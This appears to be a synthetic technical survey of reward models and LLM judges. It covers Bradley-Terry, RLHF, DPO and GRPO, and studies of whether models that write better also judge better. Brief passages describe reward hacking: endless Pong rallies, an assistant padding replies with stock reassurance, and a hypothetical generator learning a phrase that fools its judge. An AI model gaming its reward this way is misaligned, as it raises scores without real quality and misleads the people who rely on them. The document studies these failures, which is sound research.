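# Reward models and LLM judges as stand-ins for human preference: how the ability to judge relates to the ability to generate

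## Reward models, LLM judges and training on AI preferences

Reward models and LLM judges score or compare a language model's answers. Developers use them in place of people to rank and train chatbots. A language model needs further training after pretraining because at that point it only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was"; the model names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. The further training that turns such a model into a usable assistant is called post-training, and a good part of it depends on judgements about which of two answers is better.

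People can make those judgements, but not as fast as training requires. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced this problem with simulated robots and Atari games, where a learning program may need thousands of hours of experience. They had people compare a small sample of short video clips, fitted a reward function to the comparisons, and used that function to train the program. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Language model developers adopted the same method a few years later.

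Preference fine-tuning is now used alongside other methods. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Preferences matter most where no such check exists, as in most writing, advice and conversation. From here on, the generator (or policy) is the model being trained, which writes the answers, and the evaluator is any model that scores or compares them.

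### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The raw material is a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Training needs a number, though, and the usual bridge from pairs to numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a reward $r$ and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to the logistic function of the difference:

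$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + 0.368)$, or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict a player's chance of winning from the gap in points.

Fitting a reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over the labelled pairs, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. The loss on a pair is about 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer higher by 1, but about 1.31, with a much larger correction, if it scores the rejected answer higher by 1. For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

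The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the predictions. Because a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The model also gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the model, raters almost never choose the lower-reward answer when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that a rater picks at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

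### Scalar reward models, prompted judges and reasoning judges

The classic evaluator is a scalar reward model. It is made by replacing a language model's final layer, which chooses the next word, with one trained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. From early on, the evaluator could be much smaller than the generator it was used to train. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter generator, because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

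A prompted LLM judge needs no such modification. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three ways to use one: show it two answers and ask which is better, show it one answer and ask for a grade, or add a reference solution to either. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in under 24%. These models date from 2023, and the test was deliberately hard. The remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. Scalar reward models do not have this problem because, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, they score each answer independently.

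Some judges output only a verdict, while others, called reasoning judges, write out an analysis first. The analysis can make a judge much more accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. It failed 14 of 20 times under the default prompt, 6 times when asked to reason step by step, and 3 times when given a reference solution. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which the same trained 14-billion-parameter judge ran both ways on three collections of answer pairs with known winners. When the judge wrote a reflection before its final verdict instead of giving a one-token verdict, its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 92.8% on RewardBench, from 74.8% to 84.2% on RM-Bench, and from 65.2% to 71.6% on JudgeBench.

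Scalar models remain useful alongside reasoning judges. In the same comparison, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model scored 95.1% on RewardBench, higher than either version of the judge. A scalar model also needs only one pass through the network to produce a score, while a reasoning judge may write a thousand tokens. However, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that evaluators that write text typically outperform scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, and that scalar models in particular struggle when questions or answer formats differ from their training data.

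### How the score changes the generator

Reinforcement learning is the most direct route. The generator writes an answer, the evaluator scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left at that, the generator would chase the score wherever it led, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training maximises the average of

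$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the generator now produces some answer twenty times as often as the starting model did. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, and the shift pays only if the answer scores at least that much better than the alternatives. Averaged over the generator's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the common name "KL penalty".

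Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict what score the generator can expect. Answers that beat the prediction become more likely and answers that fall short become less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and measures each against the group's average. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1: the first gets a push upwards, the last a push downwards, and the middle two stay where they are. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores.)

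Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs and has no scoring step inside the training loop. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the generator's own log ratios in place of the reward. DPO still relies on an evaluator, either a person or a model, to label the pairs beforehand. Standard DPO uses a fixed dataset, often of answers by other models. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, instead drew the pairs from the model being trained, which makes the data on-policy. They tried DPO, PPO and GRPO across 40 training runs with an 8-billion-parameter reward model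 as the evaluator, and their best models came from GRPO.

In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N answers, the evaluator scores them, and the user sees the top-scoring one. This changes no weights, and it is a useful test of an evaluator because nothing else varies. Fine-tuning the generator on the top-scoring answers turns selection into a training method called rejection sampling.

These procedures update the generator using differences in score between answers to the same prompt. In on-policy training, those answers all come from the same model and tend to resemble each other. An evaluator that easily tells a strong model's essay from a weak model's may still do little better than chance at ranking these similar answers.

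### Where the preferences come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label which answer in each pair they prefer, a reward model learns from the labels, and the generator trains against the reward model. The standard example is InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors wrote example answers and also ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

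Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model in place of human raters. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the term in the Anthropic paper *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their generator wrote two answers to a prompt designed to elicit harmful content. A separate feedback model was then given both answers as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The probabilities it assigned to options A and B became the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 80% for A trains the reward model to score A about 1.4 higher than B. The researchers collected 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and then continued as in RLHF.

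When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, it put nearly all its probability on that answer, and the generator learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues found the model's choices useful but not its stated confidence, and they got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%. This in effect capped the difference in reward between any two answers at about 0.4.

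Self-rewarding training uses one model as both generator and judge. In a typical round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, then grades them under a different prompt. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model begins the next round. Constitutional AI comes close to this in its first stage, where a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but its reinforcement learning stage uses a fixed reward model. When a model judges itself, the standard of judgement changes with every update, whereas a separate evaluator's stays fixed until someone retrains it. Self-rewarding training also gets no new information about what people want unless someone adds it.

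### Why every evaluator is a proxy

Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". There are two gaps between the score and what developers care about.

The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by raters whose choices were not in the training data. The raters themselves agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so a reward model at 72% may be doing nearly as well as the labels allow. In the remaining cases, the labels provide little evidence about who is right.

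The second gap is between the raters and what people want. The InstructGPT raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to prompts that other people had written. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the finished model hedged too much on simple questions. They suspected the cause was their instruction to reward humility, which the raters had followed and the reward model had learned. AI feedback doesn't close this gap, because it replaces the rater with a model's interpretation of a written principle, which comes from that model's own training.

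Optimisation widens small gaps between an evaluator's scores and real quality, because it pushes the generator towards whatever scores well, including outputs the evaluator overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without a matching rise in quality. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward function only to comparisons from the start of training, their program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played endless identical rallies. Gathering new comparisons as behaviour changed prevented this. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in text. After too much training, their assistant attached phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

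### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The relationship between judging and generating raises three separate questions. The first is whether, across many models, those that write better answers also judge better. The second is whether a single model can judge its own answers well enough to improve on them. The third is whether a more accurate judge trains a better generator. Liu and colleagues report a close relationship between reasoning ability and judging ability, mainly in mathematics and coding, which bears on the first question. They also warn that an evaluator's accuracy on labelled pairs may not match its usefulness in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, which bears on the third.

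A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Three models, Small, Medium and Large, answer questions about calendar dates. Large writes the best answers and Small the worst. On 100 test pairs written by other models, Large picks the correct answer 90 times, Medium 75 and Small 60. The models rank in the same order for writing and judging, so the answer to the first question is yes.

Large, however, believes that 1900 was a leap year. On 80 of 100 new questions this makes no difference and it is always right. On the other 20 it gets the correct date only by a slip, in a quarter of its attempts, so a single attempt at all 100 questions earns 85 correct answers on average. Now let Large write many answers to each question and pick its own favourite. On the 20 hard questions it rejects the correct dates as mistakes, and its total falls to 80. It judged the test pairs well because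 other models mostly made errors of counting, which Large can see. It can't see its own. (The opposite failure also happens: Zheng and colleagues found an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly but graded wrongly after reading other models' answers.)

Now suppose we train Small twice, once with Large as the judge and once with Medium. Large has another weakness, which none of the test pairs covered. It accepts any answer that ends with "checked against a calendar". When Large is the judge, Small happens to produce the phrase, gets a high reward, and after enough updates ends every answer with it, right or wrong. Medium makes more mistakes than Large, but they don't favour any particular kind of answer, so over thousands of comparisons they largely cancel out and Small learns to count days. Medium therefore trains Small better than Large does, despite its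 lower score as a judge (75 against 90).

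## Comparisons across models of writing and judging ability

Small, Medium and Large came in the same order as writers and as judges. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, checked whether real models do too. They call the property generation-evaluation consistency. It needs a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, a set of instructions $\mathcal{I}$ and a preference oracle $J$, meaning the evaluator whose verdicts count as correct. The oracle ranks the models by the answers they write, which gives the ranking $R^{(g)}$. A second ranking, $R^{(e)}$, orders the same models by how well their verdicts on pairs of answers match the oracle's. The consistency is the correlation between the two:

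$$c(\mathcal{M}; J, \mathcal{I}) = \mathcal{C}(R^{(g)}, R^{(e)})$$

For $\mathcal{C}$ they use Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as writers and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 as judges. Two of them have swapped places, so the squared gaps add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. The absolute level of judging doesn't enter the formula. Five terrible judges can reach a correlation of 1 if the worst writer is also the most terrible judge.

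### Fifteen models under one oracle

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the oracle and ranked 15 models, mostly open-weight members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, many of them open-ended, and the 500 in Arena-Hard, which are harder and more technical. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 baseline, seeing the pair in both orders, and a model's win rate was its writing score. The 15 models also picked winners from the same pairs, and a model's judging score was how closely its picks agreed with GPT-4o's.

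*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that win rates against a baseline model match human rankings best when the baseline is of middling strength. Arena-Hard's baseline, an old version of GPT-4, fits that description, since models in the later, larger test won between 18% and 69% of their comparisons against it.

Agreement with the oracle was measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

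$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the baseline wins 80% of the pairs, a judge that always picks the baseline agrees with the oracle 80% of the time and gets a kappa of 0. Correcting for chance is useful in practice because raw percentage agreement barely separated good judges from poor ones in the 2024 study *Judging the Judges*.

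The correlation between writing and judging ability was 0.839 on AlpacaEval, 0.938 on WildBench and 0.971 on Arena-Hard (the paper's introduction gives 0.96 for Arena-Hard). WildBench mixes creative writing, reasoning and requests for information more evenly than the other two sets. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower AlpacaEval figure to its open-ended instructions, which leave more room for taste.

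They then used each of the 15 models in turn as the oracle, excluding it from the ranking because it would agree perfectly with itself. The correlations were generally much lower. With Llama 3 70B as the oracle, the correlation on Arena-Hard was still about 0.9, but it was far lower with small oracles such as Llama 3 8B. An oracle that chose at random would rank both writers and judges randomly, so the low correlations may reflect noise and don't necessarily mean that the two skills are only weakly related.

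The high figures have their own problem, because GPT-4o graded both the writing and the judging. A model whose preferences match GPT-4o's will score well on both, whether or not people would agree with GPT-4o.

### The pairs the filter removes

Before scoring the judges, Liu and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. This removed 58.3% of instances on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. Without the filter, the correlations drop to 0.743 and 0.793.

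The rejection rates are high. Any rate above 50% means that GPT-4o was sometimes choosing by position, because an oracle that ignores the order of the answers contradicts itself at most half the time on average, which is the rate for random guessing. The prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning, which may have contributed. Newer judges seem more consistent. In *CodeHOI* (2026), models compared computer-generated scenes of hands and objects at high reasoning effort, and reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of preferences. That is a different task, so the improvement can't all be credited to the models.

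Filtering is reasonable for measuring judges, since no judge can be expected to predict labels that are effectively random. But it tends to keep the pairs with a clear winner. For the close pairs typical of on-policy training, the unfiltered 0.793 is probably the better guide, even though noisy labels lower it.

### AlignEval and the human ranking

If judging ability predicts writing ability, a benchmark could rank models by how well they judge, without anyone reading what they write. Liu and colleagues built such a benchmark, AlignEval, from 2,671 of the filtered Arena-Hard pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each supplied a set of labels. A new model judges the pairs and is scored on its agreement with the labels.

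They tested it on 23 models, the original 15 and eight more, against the style-adjusted rankings of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. For a judging test with human labels, they used only the pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, in which one answer was clearly better. They also included IFEval, which involves no judging because a program can check whether a model followed the instructions. "Loose" refers to IFEval's more lenient grading.

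| Benchmark | Correlation with the human ranking | After averaging ranks with IFEval-Loose |
|---|---|---|
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| Judging against human labels (HelpSteer3) | 0.813 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4o grading answers to Arena-Hard | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| IFEval-Loose | 0.919 | – |

So a model's judging ability predicts how much people like its writing, and GPT-4o's preferences don't fully account for the 0.971. The labeling model's preferences still affect individual rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first under Claude's labels and tenth under GPT-4o's, while an earlier version of GPT-4o drops from second under GPT-4o's labels to joint seventh under Claude's.

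Models that write better don't always judge better. People rank Llama 3 8B well above Tulu 2 70B as a writer, but with GPT-4o's labels as the reference, Llama scores 6.4 as a judge, barely better than chance, while Tulu scores 25.5. Mistral Small, 71st in the Arena, judges slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 18th.

The wide range of ability among the models also raises the correlation, since either ranking can easily place a 2-billion-parameter model below Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the 11 models that people ranked highest, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.4 between the human ranking and AlignEval with GPT-4o labels, or about 0.55 with Claude labels. IFEval correlates no better with the human ranking among these models. These figures are rough because there are so few models (adding the twelfth raises the GPT-4o figure to 0.55), but developers choosing a judge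 usually choose among strong models, where the ranking is least informative.

### General capability as a common cause

The most awkward result in the table is IFEval's 0.919, because IFEval involves no judging yet predicts human preferences better than either version of AlignEval. The obvious explanation is that larger and better-trained models are better at most things, so writing and judging would improve together even if neither helped the other.

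One way to examine this is a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two scores correlate when a third is held fixed. In the published table, AlignEval with GPT-4o labels correlates with IFEval at about 0.82. Holding IFEval fixed lowers AlignEval's correlation with the human ranking from 0.86 to about 0.5. With 23 models, the uncertainty range for the lower figure is roughly 0.1 to 0.75.

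General capability therefore seems to account for much of the relationship, and perhaps nearly all of it, because IFEval is a narrow test that misses much of what makes a model capable. But judging ability may still provide some information of its own, which would explain why adding AlignEval to IFEval raises the correlation from 0.919 to 0.946.

If a common cause links judging and writing ability, training only one of them should break the link. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to assess writing scored 94.6 on the paper's correlation measure, against 93.6 for a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 85.4 for a prompted 7-billion-parameter one. Nobody would expect the reward model to write as well as the larger Qwen model. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a developer could raise a model's rank on their AlignEval benchmark by fine-tuning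 it to judge, without making it meaningfully better aligned. Averaging AlignEval with IFEval reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Answer keys in place of an oracle

Questions with known answers let researchers score judges without relying on another model's preferences. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and scored only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. The models' accuracy at the task correlated with their accuracy as judges at 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 in factual knowledge and 0.899 in coding.

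These figures are weaker support than they appear because every pair contains the judge's own answer. If judges always picked their own answers, a strong model that is right in 80% of the pairs would score 80% as a judge, and a weak one that is right in 30% would score 30%. Writing and judging scores would correlate almost perfectly even though no model had assessed the answers. Real models don't behave quite like this, but we can't tell from this design how much of the correlation comes from self-preference.

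The problem affects *JudgeBench* less, because GPT-4o wrote the answer pairs for all the judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems itself and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Coding was the exception, with every model tested better at solving the problems than at judging the answers. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the right answer in only 64.3% of the pairs.

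### Newer models and human labels

The closest thing to a human-oracle replication with newer models is a study of safety judging, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026). Professional annotators labelled prompts and answers, and the study tested 13 judges against those labels, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It then compared judging accuracy with performance on other benchmarks, leaving out three specialised safety judges. Tests of general and multilingual knowledge predicted judging accuracy only loosely, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two datasets. IFEval, which predicts the Arena ranking well, had no significant correlation with judging accuracy. GPT-oss-20b was highly safe itself but poor at recognising unsafe prompts in one dataset.

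With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. Alloula and colleagues do offer a plausible reason for the weak correlation. Their judges tended to apply the standard of safety they had learned in training, even when the prompt set out a different one. Under one altered definition, average accuracy on a multilingual set of prompts was 57.5%, compared with 68.1% when the researchers described the same rule as a way of sorting requests into categories 1 and 2. The judges could apply the rule, but the word "unsafe" made them less accurate. A model's judging score therefore depends partly on whether the oracle's standard matches the one the model already has.

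*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) covers more recent models but compares judging with classification, not writing. Qwen 3.8 27B was the best classifier, but its agreement with the reference judges was 0.52, behind Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.60. In two families of models, the 9-billion-parameter versions had less than half the agreement of the 27-billion-parameter ones. That fits the general-capability explanation, though Qwen's result shows that models can rank differently on the two tasks.

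The same study found that the ranking of judges hardly changed (a correlation of 0.99) when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reference. However, two frontier references may produce the same ranking partly because they are wrong about the same answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors by frontier judges from different companies correlated at 0.42 on RewardBench, compared with 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one.

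Human labels give less consistent rankings of judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 judges on 35 combinations of language and criterion, and the same judge came first under all three prompts in only four of them. Rankings under different prompts correlated at 0.74 on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4 was the best small judge at matching human scores for summaries but ninth at matching large models' scores for conversations, although the two tests differed in task as well as in who supplied the reference scores. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 judges with people, the older Llama 3 70B came first with a correlation of 0.880, narrowly ahead of GPT-4.5 at 0.874 and GPT-4.1 at 0.862. Once most judges are good enough, small changes in the test can reorder them. When the resulting rankings disagree with one another, no ranking of models by writing ability can closely match them all.

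For some kinds of error, stronger models may even be worse judges. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of seven judges in general capability, was the worst at spotting omissions, while GPT-4o mini, the weakest, tied for first. The comparison used 50 items and the judges' scores spanned only 10 points, so the result could be chance, but a similar pattern appeared in the original test, where a different model wrote the flawed answers.

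### A judge's agreement with itself

Liu and colleagues treated self-contradiction as a sign that their oracle was unsure, but self-agreement does not necessarily mean that a judge is right.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two judges small enough to run locally, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A tiny GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama was more consistent but less accurate, overrating answers by 23 points on average against Qwen's 9.5. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, since the scores of any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average.

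Results from two old, small judges grading the work of an even weaker model are weak evidence of how closely frontier judges agree with people. But any judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. For example, a judge that gives every answer 70 is perfectly consistent, but its scores don't show which answers people prefer.

Stronger judges show a smaller version of the same gap. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare research ideas on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. When the order of the ideas was reversed, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons and Opus in at least 80.3%. The two models agreed exactly with people at nearly the same rate, 63.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.0% for Opus. People agreed exactly with each other only 44.0% of the time, and most disagreements between people and models involved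 ties rather than opposite verdicts.

That low human figure is the best argument for rating judges by their consistency instead. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes this because human annotators are also inconsistent, and expensive. It estimates that repeating its checks with experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. Human labels are a poor standard where people can't agree on an answer, but consistency doesn't show whether a judge is right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating statistical reliability figures computed without correct labels as a measure of a judge's ability. A judge that changes its preference when A and B are shown in the opposite order has given at least one unsound verdict, but a judge that prefers A in both orders may still be wrong.

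### From a ranking to self-improvement

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could better supervise itself if generation-evaluation consistency holds during training. However, they compared finished models, not successive versions of one model. Even if the consistency did hold during training, it would mean only that a model's judging improves as its writing does, and its judgments might still be too poor for the model to learn from.

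In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge whether answers by three generally weaker models were correct. Models that were better at answering the questions were also better at judging the answers. Within a single model, however, whether it could answer a given question was often only weakly related to whether it judged an answer to that question accurately. After controlling for whether the judged answer was correct, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and it never reached 0.5.

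Holding that correctness fixed matters because the judges marked too many answers correct. For Llama 3.1 405B, the excess was about 20 percentage points. This bias causes few errors on easy questions, where the weaker models are usually right and the judge also gets the question right. It causes more when the answer being judged is wrong. Even on questions it had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Llama was only around 60% accurate when judging other models' wrong answers.

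Lin and colleagues partly remedied this by showing the judge its own answer as a reference, which raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average. But when the judge's own answer is wrong, it grades against a wrong reference, and on MMLU-Pro the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than half the questions. It looks even less promising for a model grading itself, since the reference and the answer being graded are likely to share the same errors.

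Using a separate model as the judge has a related limit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers as the answer key for grading other models, and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A generator that becomes more accurate than such a judge therefore loses marks for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

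The relevant measure for self-improvement is the generation-verification gap, which is the change in accuracy when a model uses its own verdicts to filter or reweight its answers. Large ranked first as both writer and judge, but its gap was negative.

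## Tests of whether one model can judge its own answers

Before the generation-verification gap had a standard definition, researchers used other tests of whether a model that can answer a question can also judge an answer to it. The early results were mostly discouraging.

### The Generative AI Paradox

The best-known name for the problem comes from the title of *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023). In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that the friends had sketched only one design. West and colleagues proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking text without first acquiring the understanding a human expert would need.

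"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two ways. In the selective tests, a model answered a task freely and then tried to pick the right answer to the same task from a list. In the interrogative tests, it answered multiple-choice questions about text it had just written. Crowd workers rated the free answers and took the multiple-choice tests themselves. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at answering but lost to them at selecting. GPT-4's accuracy at selecting the right summary of a document depended on the wrong options. It scored 100% when they were off-topic and 19% when they were subtly wrong, while people remained accurate on both.

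Under the paradox, a person who writes as well as a model should understand more than the model does. This comparison doesn't settle whether a model can improve its own work by choosing among its drafts, because a model could be much worse than a person at spotting the best of eight drafts and still do better than picking one at random. Also, most of the candidates in the selective tests were not the model's own answers.

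*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) tested something closer to ordinary judging. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions and then graded answers to them without an answer key. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but graded only 80% of other models' answers correctly. PaLM-2 graded 70% correctly and GPT-3.5 62%, which is worse than they would have done by marking every answer correct (about 71% and 67%, respectively).

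GPT-4 sometimes misgraded answers to questions it had answered correctly, rejecting 356 of 1,658 correct answers and accepting 118 of 578 wrong ones. It failed to mark about 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct.

GPT-4 also accepted right answers to questions it had got wrong, in 35 of the 45 cases where another model had answered correctly. Oh and colleagues count this as a failure because the grade doesn't follow from the model's own answer, and they suspect that the graders tend to accept whatever answer they are given. That is probably true of PaLM-2, which accepted 262 of 313 wrong answers even on questions it had solved. GPT-4 was much more selective, so it may have recognised some names that it had failed to recall. If so, what they count as a failure is an ability a model needs to improve on its own answers. But 45 cases is a small sample, and GPT-4 probably accepts more wrong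 answers on questions it can't solve.

### Generator-validator consistency

In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a measure of how often a model's answers agree with its own checks of them.

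In some tasks, Li and colleagues asked a model at random for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, then asked it whether the answer was correct. The model was consistent if it accepted an answer it had been asked to get right or rejected one it had been asked to get wrong. Had they asked only for correct answers, a model that always said yes would have looked perfectly consistent. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer out of two options shown in random order. Random verdicts would give a consistency of 50% in both kinds of task.

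GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, GPT-3.5 79.1% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on trivia but only 75.6% on addition and subtraction and 62.0% on puzzles that involve changing one number in a sum to reach a new total.

Higher consistency isn't always better, though. Suppose a model must change one number in 4×19 + 3×11 so that the total becomes 52. It offers 4×7 + 3×11, which makes 61, and then marks this answer wrong. The measure counts an inconsistency, but the check was correct, and the model could use it to discard the answer and try again. A perfectly consistent model would approve everything it wrote in earnest, and would gain nothing from checking. (Consistency can still be useful as a filter. Fine-tuning Alpaca on the cases where answer and check agreed improved both skills.)

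In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared judging and generating more directly by asking models to choose among answers they had already generated. The models were not reliably better at choosing than at generating.

### Defining and measuring the gap

Whether judging is "better" than generating is an awkward question, because the two scores have different baselines: a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right and almost no trivia questions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid the comparison by measuring what the verdicts are worth. Take a generator $f$ with average accuracy $J(f)$. A verifier $g$ scores its answers, and a weighting rule $w$ turns those scores into new probabilities, so that answers with high scores count for more. The generation-verification gap is the change in accuracy:

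$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's score. For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

The simplest rule is to keep the accepted answers and discard the rest. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and accepts a share $t$ of its correct answers and a share $u$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy after filtering is

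$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)u}$$

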